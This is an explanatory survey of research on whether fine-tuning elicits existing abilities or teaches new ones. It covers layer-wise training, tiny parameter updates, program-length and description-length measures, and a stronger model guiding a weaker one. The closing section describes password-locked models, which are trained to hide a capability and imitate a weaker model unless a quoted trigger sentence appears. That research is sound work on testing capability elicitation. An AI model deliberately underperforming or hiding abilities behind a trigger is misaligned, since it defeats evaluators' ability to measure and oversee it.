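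Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023), in *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, ranked BERT's layers by how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each layer's weights, using about 100 examples per task. Training at most five of the 12 layers brought most tasks within about 5% of full fine-tuning. RTE again fell short, as did STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are. Lodha and colleagues didn't test the same number of top layers, so their result supports training a few layers but doesn't show whether the top ones would have done as well.

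### Why the last layers change most

A common reason for training the top layers is that ordinary fine-tuning changes them most. Zhao and colleagues measured this in OLMo2, a family of open language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They compared the hidden states of the base and fine-tuned 32B models on a similarity scale where 1 means the same structure. Similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When they fine-tuned the 13B model themselves, the weights in its last layer changed about twice as much as those in its early layers.

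The layers near the output may change most during fine-tuning only because training works backwards from the error at the output and tends to adjust the nearest layers most. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this explanation in 240 training runs with 15 models. It compared the hidden states for the same 290 inputs before and after each run, at seven depths. The change grew towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs.

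For five of the models, Billa then forced every layer to change by the same proportion. After each training step, a program rescaled the update $\Delta W_\ell$ of every layer $\ell$, without altering its direction, so that

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert}{\lVert W_\ell \rVert} = 0.001$$

If an ordinary step would have changed the last layer by 0.2% and the first by 0.02%, each now changed by 0.1%. The table gives the slope of hidden-state change against depth for four small models that Billa trained further on predicting the next word. A positive slope means the hidden states changed more near the output.

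| Model | Slope in ordinary training | Slope with equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |

These results don't support a general explanation of the slope. The size of the updates accounts for all of it in the small Pythia model, about 40% in CodeGen, and none in GPT-2 or OPT. This split matches the design of the layers, since Pythia and CodeGen run the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel, while GPT-2 and OPT run them in sequence. Larger models don't fit that pattern. With equal-sized updates, the slope was 0.265 in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and only 0.099 in OPT-1.3B.

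Even with equal steps, the hidden state at layer 12 contains the effects of changes in the 11 layers below it. It would therefore be unsurprising for deeper hidden states to change somewhat more, even if no layer had a special role.

A layer that changes a lot isn't necessarily a good one to train. Billa put LoRA matrices either in the layers that had changed most or in randomly chosen ones, keeping the number of trained weights the same. In Mamba, a non-transformer model that changes mostly in its last layer, the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons. In BERT, random layers did better on two of three objectives, including BERT's original objective of filling in missing words. Spreading the matrices over all layers beat both choices in most cases. These tests measured performance on the training objective, not benchmark accuracy, and did not include the question-and-answer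 fine-tuning that modern assistants get.

### Mathematics and toxicity scores by depth

Zhao and colleagues did compare benchmark scores. They divided each OLMo2 model into five equal blocks of layers, put LoRA matrices in some of the blocks, and kept the number of trained weights roughly constant. On GSM8K, they report these results:

| Model | All layers | Best blocks | Score of best blocks | Weak block | Score of weak block |
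|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.19 | | | Last fifth | 0.135 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | Second fifth | 0.375 | | |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | Second to fourth fifths | 0.30 | First fifth | 0.22 |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | Second and third fifths | 0.32 | First fifth | 0.25 |

The paper names its blocks inconsistently. In the main text, "top" means the layers nearest the output, but in an appendix it means the first layers, and the last ones are called "tail". The main text also describes the winning block of the 7B model as "upper-middle", although its code, 01000, places it second from the input.

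Training only the last fifth of the 1B model's layers clearly did worse than training all of them. Training the middle layers had a large advantage only in the 7B model. If the test used all 1,319 GSM8K problems, a score near 0.3 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a three-point lead for the best of several combinations is weak evidence.

The absolute scores are a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues give no GSM8K accuracy for the untrained base models, so we can't calculate what share of any gain a block recovered, or be sure there was a gain. The best 32B result is also below the best 7B result, which is strange if the scores reflect mathematical ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a far higher score, 72.2% on GSM8K, from the 32B base model of the next generation, Olmo 3, with a program of only 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte). Olmo 3 had different pretraining,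 so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a few good examples in the prompt might have beaten every trained version of OLMo2 in the table. If so, the experiment mostly compared how well different blocks learn a way of answering.

The team's results on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, follow a smoother pattern. They divided OLMo2-13B into ten blocks and trained one at a time. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first block to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last. If the task was the usual choice between two labels, every block scored below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. In that case, the differences may reflect how strongly training each block pushed the model towards one label, rather than how well the model recognized toxic text.

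Zhao and colleagues also copied blocks of layers from the fine-tuned models into the base models and vice versa. For the 13B model, they report changes in MMLU accuracy of between −0.2 and +0.3 percentage points, which are too small to link an effect to particular layers.

Another study found the opposite pattern for mathematics. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, trained one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time on a large set of mathematics problems and averaged the gains on GSM8K and a harder benchmark, MATH. Training higher layers raised scores more than training lower ones and did less damage to general knowledge. The gains were only a percentage point or two, as one might expect from training a single layer. The studies differ in their models, their training data and the number of layers trained together, and any of these could explain the disagreement. There is not yet a reliable rule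 about which depth is best for mathematics.

### Changing only the output projection

Training only the output projection is the most limited way to fine-tune the top of a model. Chen and colleagues, whose new projection made Llama 2 start the bakery problem properly, used this method to define "superficial knowledge" as whatever a model can gain without changing its layers. They trained the projection to copy the chat model rather than on written solutions, which could have added knowledge that the chat model lacked.

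The gap recovered in each test follows from the scores of four pairs of base and chat models. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench contains harmful requests.

| Base model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Toxic responses | Harmful responses on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% | 100% | 93% |
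| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The new projection almost completely reproduced the chat models' safety, but it recovered only a quarter to three fifths of their gains in mathematics. The safety test is easy to score well on because all the AdvBench requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score without telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Changing how a response starts may be enough to produce a refusal. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens of a response, and that the new projection removed nearly all of that difference, while later differences were harder to remove.

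They conclude from the remaining gap in mathematics that reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge. Their examples include the wrong sum in the bakery problem and a question about a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. With the new projection, Llama 2 set out the runner solution in the chat model's style but multiplied by three only once, answering 180 metres instead of 540.

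Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be present without being linearly readable, and their own scores support this. Methods that train more than the output projection raised the Olmo 3 7B base model's GSM8K score to as high as 67.6%. A low score with the new projection therefore reflects the limits of the projection more than those of the model. But if any amount of further training counts as reading out knowledge, no training could count as teaching, so a definition has to limit the trained part by something other than its position in the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues limit its length in bits.

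An additional experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the view that the gains come from access to old knowledge, even in mathematics. They trained a variant of the method that adjusts the scores of the most likely next tokens without using the hidden states. Llama 2 7B and 13B have the same vocabulary, so an adjustment learned on the 7B model also works on the 13B model. It raised the 7B model's score on GSM8K from 3.7% to 11.1% and the 13B model's from 6.6% to 16.8%. Both models received the same adjustment, so the 13B model's higher score must come from what it could already do.

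### Right answers in the wrong language

Researchers can separate what a model knows from how it answers by asking it the same questions in several languages. In *CoCo-CoLa*, Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) used the same set of factual questions in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They fine-tuned three Llama models and one Gemma model, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on one language at a time. No fact in the training questions appeared in the test.

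The models shared much of their knowledge between languages. On average, about 60% of the questions that a model got right in at least one of two languages were right in both. The researchers then counted correct answers given in either the question's language or English, and calculated the share given in the question's language. They left out questions whose answer is the same in both languages, as many names are. The last column is the product of the two figures.

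| Llama 3.2 3B, questions in French | Right in French or English | Share of these in French | Right in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.6% | 52.5% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuned on English | 62.6% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuned on French | 53.0% | 89.5% | 47.4% |

The model fine-tuned in English found more of the right answers than the one fine-tuned in French, but gave most of them in English. A test that accepted only French answers would wrongly suggest that English fine-tuning had achieved nothing and that French fine-tuning had taught the model many facts.

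Rahmati and colleagues next trained only some layers of the English-trained versions on another language. Training the later layers brought accuracy in that language close to that of full fine-tuning, and it worked better than training the earlier layers. For Hindi, it beat full fine-tuning in the two smaller Llama models. After they trained the later layers on a mixture of languages, with only 200 examples of each, 78% to 87% of the models' correct answers were in the language of the question, on average.

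This is about as clear a case of access to old knowledge as layer experiments can provide. The training data did not include the tested facts, the model could already produce the answers in English, and training a part of the model near the output let it produce them in the right language. The result also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the last layers of the same 3B model convert English answers into the language of the question.

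However, the "final layers" in this experiment were a large part of the model, with 6 of 16 layers in the smallest model and 14 of 28 in the 3B model. In the 8B model, training the second half improved the choice of language most, but accuracy depended less on which half the researchers trained. Most of the languages are also closely related, and the base models had seen all of them in pretraining. A language nearly absent from pretraining would be a different test, because the model would have to learn the words as well as when to use them.

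### Which tasks gain from training the top layers

Training only the top layers works best when the lower layers have mostly determined the answer and the model only has to express it differently. The clearest example is changing the output language, and another is changing the style and first words of a response. Classifying film reviews is also an example, since BERT's frozen hidden states already contained most of the information the task needs.

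Training only the top layers recovers less of the full fine-tuning score when the frozen layers would have to process the text differently. With three trained layers, BERT fell well short of full fine-tuning on judging grammar and on RTE. Billa found a stronger effect when training models to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. BERT and Mamba both needed training in every layer to come within 5% of the full result. Mamba needed only its last two layers when trained on its original objective of predicting the next word.

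In mathematics problems, a new output projection can start a step-by-step solution, but the layers below it have to keep track of the quantities. The share of the gain that top-layer training recovers will therefore vary with the base model, as it did between Mistral and Llama 2.

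## How little information it takes to raise a score

The layer experiments tested where a change to the model helps, but not how large the change has to be. If a few hundred bits of new information raise a model's score by a lot, most of the information its answers depend on must already have been in the model. Researchers have measured the size of the change by counting the trained parameters, by finding the shortest program that gets a good score from the model, and by estimating how many bits the model learns from its training examples. These methods can give very different results for the same training run.

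### A few parameters anywhere in the model

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes fine-tuning only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across model families, sizes and types of task, the share of the gap recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grows. For example, on a logarithmic scale, a curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would give 19% at 10 and 81% at 1,000. The parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

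Counting weights is a good argument for elicitation here, though it was a poor one when the trained part was four whole layers with 872 million weights. A hundred 16-bit parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, and the MMLU answer key takes 28,084 bits. The positions of the parameters can't carry information about the task either, because the experimenter picks them at random. The argument is much weaker for the 95% figure, since 10,000 such parameters could hold 160,000 bits.

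Random placement also counts against the idea that the top layers have a special role in bringing out old knowledge. If an experimenter picks ten parameters at random from a model with 32 equal-sized layers, there is a 26% chance that none of them is in the last four layers. With 100 parameters, about 12 or 13 would be there on average. Since randomly placed parameters can produce a large gain, training doesn't have to concentrate on the top layers, and a gain from training those layers doesn't show that the obstacle was in them. Changes to lower layers also affect the output, and they can affect how the model looks up a fact, which top-layer training can't do for a given text. The top layers may still be a good choice, but testing that would require training the same small number of parameters in those layers only.

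Earlier work trained larger random selections of weights. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports results close to full fine-tuning from training a random subset of the weights, provided the learning rate was right. Training whole columns of the weight matrices worked less well than training scattered weights. Full fine-tuning had a larger advantage on larger datasets, which the paper attributes to those datasets requiring more parameters to fit.

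The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the task. In a related method, each trained parameter moves many weights at once in a fixed random direction. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) applied this method to image classifiers and found that sorting pictures into 100 categories took more trained parameters than sorting them into 10, although the networks were almost the same size. Training a very small version of BERT to classify film reviews failed below a sharp threshold in the number of trained parameters and succeeded above it. The paper warns against generalizing from this one small model to large ones.

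### Thirteen numbers for the whole model

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number further with a method called TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA trains at least 3 million parameters in Llama 3 8B. TinyLoRA replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the directions in which $W$ has the strongest effect. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, so training changes only the $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. Thirteen trained numbers can therefore adjust every layer of the model, although having so few limits how much information training can add.

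The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K math problems with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the correct solutions more probable. Training only 13 parameters raised the score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. When the team instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, it scored 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

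Morris and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the kind of information in the training data. A written solution contains the author's wording and layout along with the mathematics, with nothing to mark which parts matter. A reward for a right answer provides at most one bit of information, all of it about whether the answer is right. With 7,500 problems, four solutions each and three passes through the data, the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers could store only 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the length of the sentence "Think it through in steps."

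The model may have learned something close to that sentence. Morris and colleagues propose that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers, which often improve results in mathematics. They also trained models on harder problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The gap recovered is calculated from the average scores, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

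| Model | Very few parameters | A few hundred | About 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29% (16) | 80% (252) | 93% (129,024) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66% (13) | 87% (196) | 96% (100,352) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | | 29% (196) | 80% (100,352) |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K may be partly an artefact of a low starting score. Morris and colleagues give the untrained 7B model 76% in the GSM8K experiment but 88.2% in the tests on six benchmarks, where training 13 numbers raised it only to 91.8%. If the difference comes from the prompt or the grading, changing those would have produced 12 of the 15 points without any training.

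The result is also weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems, because the two Instruct models had already learned to follow instructions in an earlier round of fine-tuning. The 13 numbers may bring out something the models learned then. Llama models also typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, training would still give access to old knowledge, but that knowledge might be memorized problems rather than a general skill in mathematics.

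### The shortest program that reaches a score

Parameter counts can't be compared with prompts, which train no parameters at all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put both on one scale by measuring the length of a computer program. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\,\}$$

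A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would have to contain English, arithmetic and some way of planning a solution, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional task complexity allows the program to use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting their length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

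The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks need a long program on their own but only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that work. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained training examples, and others contained the weights of a trained LoRA. The researchers used the language model to compress the prompts and examples, because text the model predicts well takes few bits to store. They counted the Python script and everything stored in it toward a program's length, but not the standard software libraries.

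On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A 4,358-bit program raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. That program was probably a compressed prompt, since prompts generally did best among the shortest programs, training examples among the medium ones and LoRA weights among the longest. In translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7B model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

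The 32B model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so the last six points took roughly 275 times as much information as all the earlier improvement. The earlier improvement looks like elicitation, but the last six points could come from teaching or from a less efficient way of bringing out what the model already had.

The team also compared OLMo3-7B at different stages of training. With random weights, no program they tried got the model above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best result was 67.6%, with a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. The random model presumably reached 26.6% because some instructions, such as a ban on commas, are easy to satisfy by accident.

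Finished assistant models needed much less information. Beyond about 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, longer programs hardly improved their scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training reduces the information needed to reach them. But post-training may also have taught the models the tasks, because their post-training data included the training sets of GSM8K and IFEval.

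All of these lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably very loose. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the program that reached the best GSM8K score after pretraining was 50 billion bits long. That is about the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, so the program evidently stored a complete set of new weights. Its length reflects how it stored the result more than how much the model had to learn. The mathematics examples used for training take only about 30 million bits, so a program that contained them and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length, if the training is exactly repeatable.

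A short program isn't always evidence of elicitation. On a fixed benchmark, it can raise the score by storing the answers, and the whole MMLU answer key fits in 28,084 bits, or about 3.5 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task by a distribution of questions, including ones nobody has written yet, and an answer key doesn't help with those. Their definition sets no length at which adaptation stops being superficial. They say there is no principled way to choose one, so they study the whole curve of score against program length.

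### Excess description length

Program length measures what someone has to supply to the model. Donoway and colleagues wanted to measure what the model learns from its training data that helps on new examples. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), uses the model's loss, which in bits is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives the right answer. A model that guesses among four options gives the right one a probability of 0.25, so its loss is 2 bits.

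Record the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it for the first time. Add these losses up over all $n$ examples, then subtract $n$ times the average loss of the finished model on a separate test set:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n) - n\bar{L}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the recorded loss on example $i$, and $\bar{L}$ is the finished model's average test loss. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a list of questions, and both have the same model. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities, both train their copies on it, and they continue down the list. The sum of the recorded losses is the total number of bits she sends. If they had started with the finished model, she would have needed about $n\bar{L}$ bits, so EDL is the number of extra bits she sends because the model had not yet learned the task.

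Suppose two models each train on 1,000 four-option questions, and each model's loss falls from 2 bits to 0.5. At a loss of 0.5 bits, a model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 0.71. The first model's loss stays at 2 for five examples and then drops straight to 0.5. The second model's loss falls evenly over all 1,000 examples.

| | Sum of losses before training on each example | 1,000 × final test loss | EDL |
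|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after five examples | 5 × 2 + 995 × 0.5 = 507.5 bits | 500 bits | 7.5 bits |
| Even fall over 1,000 examples | about 1,250 bits | 500 bits | about 750 bits |

Both models start and finish with the same loss, so comparing scores before and after training would not distinguish them, but their EDLs differ by a factor of 100. This suggests that the first model only had to learn which of its existing abilities to use, while the second had to develop a new one.

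Five examples can be enough because an answer can also show what kind of response the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses, depending on the task. Suppose, for example, that a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain input. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so seeing that answer provides 3 bits of information and leaves only one possible rule. Yes-or-no answers provide at most 1 bit on average, but an unlikely answer can provide more.

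### Random labels, missing concepts and formats

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified models of learning to work out what EDL measures. In one, the labels are random. If there are four equally likely labels, each training answer takes 2 bits to encode before the model has seen it, and each test answer also takes 2 bits after training. EDL over $n$ training answers is therefore $2n - 2n = 0$, however long training continues. The model may memorize every training answer, but that doesn't help it predict the answers to new questions.

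This makes random labels a useful check on the method. It also means that fine-tuning can teach a model something new even when EDL is low. The random two-digit codes that Tan and colleagues planted in their training data were new to the model, and the LoRA stored most of their bits, yet they would add nothing to EDL if the test covered other users. Learning a thousand unrelated facts about history would also add nothing if the test covered different facts. EDL is much better suited to skills, where one example helps with another, than to separate facts.

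The share of test questions that a rule applies to matters in a similar way. If training teaches a rule that saves 1.5 bits per question on 2% of the test questions, the average loss falls by only 0.03 bits. Someone worried about a rare but dangerous ability would have to measure EDL on a test of that ability, because learning it would hardly change the average loss on a general test.

Another of the simplified models describes a task made up of $K$ separate concepts. Each training example covers one of them at random, and the model learns a concept the first time it sees it, which reduces the loss on that concept by $\Delta$ bits. The expected EDL after $n$ examples is roughly

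$$\mathrm{EDL} \approx \Delta\left[K\left(1 - e^{-n/K}\right) - n\,e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1.5 bits for each, the EDL per example first rises and then falls. When five examples are enough, it starts falling right after the fifth.

| Training examples | EDL per example, five examples are enough | EDL per example, 100 concepts to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 bits | 0.07 bits |
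| 179 | 0.04 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0075 bits | 0.15 bits |

After ten examples, the model with 100 concepts to learn has seen fewer than ten of them and still does poorly on the test, so it has gained little that generalizes. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, when the model has seen around 83% of the concepts. After that, most examples cover concepts it has already seen. Donoway and colleagues regard an early rise in EDL per example as a sign of teaching and a steady fall as a sign of elicitation.

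Learning an answer format can produce a misleading fall in EDL per example. Suppose the wording around each answer takes 3 bits to encode for the first five examples and none afterwards. The answer takes 2 bits throughout, because the model never learns anything about the subject. EDL over the whole output is 15 bits. Per example, it falls from 3 bits after five examples to 0.15 after 100, as it would if training had elicited knowledge of the subject. EDL over the answer alone is zero. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format beforehand.

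The result also depends on the training algorithm. The model that needed five examples might need 1,000 with a much lower learning rate, which would raise its EDL from 7.5 bits to about 750 even though it started with the same knowledge. Donoway and colleagues call this dependence a feature, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they use data. But it's a serious weakness when EDL is used to distinguish elicitation from teaching. A model with a single trainable 16-bit number could have an EDL of 750 bits if training changed that number slowly enough, even though the number can't store more than 16 bits. A high EDL is therefore evidence of teaching only if the experimenter has tried to make training efficient, and comparing models requires the same care with each.

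### Measuring EDL in models that were taught a skill first

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML paper, tests these ideas on real models, including Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which, judging by its name, was trained on simple children's stories. The tasks range from arithmetic and reading comprehension to science questions and multi-step reasoning. In some cases, a few bits from a single training example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

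The scaling patterns matched the simplified models. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily on tasks classed as elicitation but rose at first on tasks classed as teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL dropped to almost zero.

Patterns like these would be weak evidence if Donoway and colleagues had only guessed which abilities each model had, so they added an ability themselves. They taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. They report that teaching the skill first changed the task's pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100.

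This is the best evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows. But a low EDL doesn't necessarily mean the model had the ability, because a simple new rule can also take very few bits to teach. The experiment compares the same task with and without the earlier lesson. For an ordinary benchmark, there is usually no second copy of the model known to lack the ability, so the researcher has to judge whether 500 bits is a lot for that task.

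*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict when a LoRA has too few parameters to match full fine-tuning. On elicitation tasks, performance dropped once the EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter, while on teaching tasks the limit was above 1 bit. An elicitation task with an EDL of 100 bits would thus need roughly 1,000 to 10,000 trained parameters, about the number that recovered 95% of the gap in the random-parameter experiments. Donoway and colleagues say these limits are empirical and their theoretical basis is an open question.

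If the limits hold for top-layer training, the number of trained parameters almost never limits the gain. Even at 0.01 bits per parameter, the top four layers of Llama 3 8B could take in more than 8 million bits before falling behind full fine-tuning. When training them recovers only part of the gain, the more likely reason is their position in the model.

### Where the three measures disagree

The same LoRA, with a million trained parameters, can produce very different program lengths and EDLs. This example is invented, and its program lengths are rough.

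| What happens in training | Shortest program known | EDL |
|---|---|---|
| The loss drops after five examples | A few thousand bits, for the examples and the code | 7.5 bits |
| The loss takes 1,000 examples to drop, only because the learning rate is too low | The same, since the program can use a better learning rate | About 750 bits |
| The model memorizes 1,000 random answers from A to D | At least 2,000 bits to answer those questions, and no program helps with new ones | 0 bits on new questions |

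The parameter count is one million each time, which shows only that the LoRA had ample capacity. Parameter counts are informative when they are tiny, because they then strictly limit what training could have stored. Program length is the fairest way to compare a prompt with fine-tuning, but it includes the full text of the examples, most of which the model may already be able to predict. EDL leaves out the predictable part, but it depends on how well the training went.

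EDL can't yet give a figure for the 13-parameter result, because that result depended on reinforcement learning and EDL has so far been limited to supervised training. Donoway and colleagues write that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further work.

### Why the same small update fails in smaller models

Small updates don't work equally well on every model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct on only 29 reasoning traces, full records of how DeepSeek R1, another model, worked through problems. The 32B version recovered substantial reasoning performance, but the 1.5B and 7B versions improved only slightly or got worse.

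The researchers tested whether the larger model learned more from the traces simply because it had more trainable weights. They trained a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest ordinary kind, on the 32B model. It had 0.03% as many trainable parameters and still produced a substantial improvement. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, likewise found that a rank-1 LoRA could bring out most of the new capabilities of reasoning models. Morris and colleagues saw the same trend with size, with larger Qwen models needing fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of the full result.

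*Scale-Dependent Elicitation* suggests, based on its result, that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. That is plausible, but larger models may also learn new things faster. The rank-1 experiment shows that the 32B model didn't need many trainable weights, but not whether it used a method it already had or learned a new one from 29 demonstrations. Reasoning traces also tend to be long, so 29 of them can contain far more than a few bits of information.

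The small models' loss on held-out text improved even though their benchmark scores did not. They had learned something that generalized, perhaps the style of the traces, without getting better at finding answers. EDL is based on loss, so it would have counted this as information learned. A researcher who uses EDL to explain a benchmark gain has to check that the two rise together.

Small models can also fail because the training is unsuitable, so a poor result after a small update doesn't show that the ability was missing. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a small budget with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. General instruction-following models improved markedly on mathematics with a rank-256 LoRA, which has many more parameters than a rank-1 LoRA, and learned to write longer chains of reasoning. Two models that the paper describes as heavily specialized,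 Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, got much worse. The paper attributes this to noisy updates that interfered with what they could already do.

### Ten bits from a stronger model

A small amount of information can also contain the answer itself. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used two models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Haiku attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus's answers supplied ten bits, and Haiku then revised its solution without any change to either model's weights.

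After the ten answers, Haiku solved some of the problems that it had got wrong and Opus had got right: 23% to 72% of them on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. These results alone don't show that Haiku already knew the answers and needed only a hint.

A control experiment suggests that part of that is probably true. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the procedure with Haiku answering its own questions, so no information came from outside. In another version, Opus both wrote and answered the questions. The table gives the share of the problems that Haiku then solved. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks, and GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam contain difficult academic questions.

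| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

On the easier benchmarks, Haiku achieved most of the recovery without help from Opus. It did so by checking its own work, or sometimes just by trying again, since the team had selected problems on which its first attempt happened to fail. The bits from Opus added about four percentage points on GSM8K. Having Opus write the questions helped more on the two harder benchmarks in the table, but Haiku then also received the text of the questions, which can contain hints and amounts to far more than ten bits.

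We can't use the bits that came from Opus to judge what Haiku knew, because Opus could see the correct answer when it replied. On a four-option test such as GPQA, identifying the right choice takes only 2 bits, so the answers to two yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it A or B?", would be enough for a model that knew nothing about the subject. Ten such answers can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

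Rinberg and colleagues think such questions would be useless to, for example, a small model that can't work out the first five decimal places of √17. But if the model asks whether the digits are above 50,000 and keeps halving the range, 17 truthful answers are enough to find them. The model would give the right digits without having known them or being able to calculate them.

The important difference is whether the same bits work for every question. Haiku received ten new bits for each problem, so 1,000 problems would take 10,000 bits. The 4,358-bit program for OLMo3-32B was the same for every GSM8K problem, as were the 13 numbers in TinyLoRA. A fixed update of that size can't contain the answers to an unlimited supply of new problems, so the model has to work them out with what it already has, plus any short rule the update may have added.

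## Experiments on models with a known hidden ability

When a small update produces a large gain, the ability was probably in the model already. Researchers can't check this in an ordinary base model because they don't know exactly what it learned in pretraining. Some therefore create a model with a known hidden ability or known knowledge, either by teaching it to hide something it can do or by writing all of its pretraining text themselves. They then measure how much of that ability or knowledge fine-tuning brings out. Donoway and colleagues took a similar approach when they tested EDL on a model they had first taught a skill.

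### How to lock an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether fine-tuning reveals abilities that a model doesn't show when prompted. They trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

The training data contained each problem twice. One copy had a password, the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", before and after the problem, and the model learned to answer it well. The other copy had no password or a wrong one, and the model learned to imitate the answers of a weak model such as Pythia-1B. Most of these second copies had a wrong password, so the model had to learn to recognize the exact sentence.

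The researchers then tried to bring out the ability without the password by fine-tuning on new problems with correct answers. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so it replaces the fully fine-tuned score in calculating the gap recovered.

### One demonstration or several hundred

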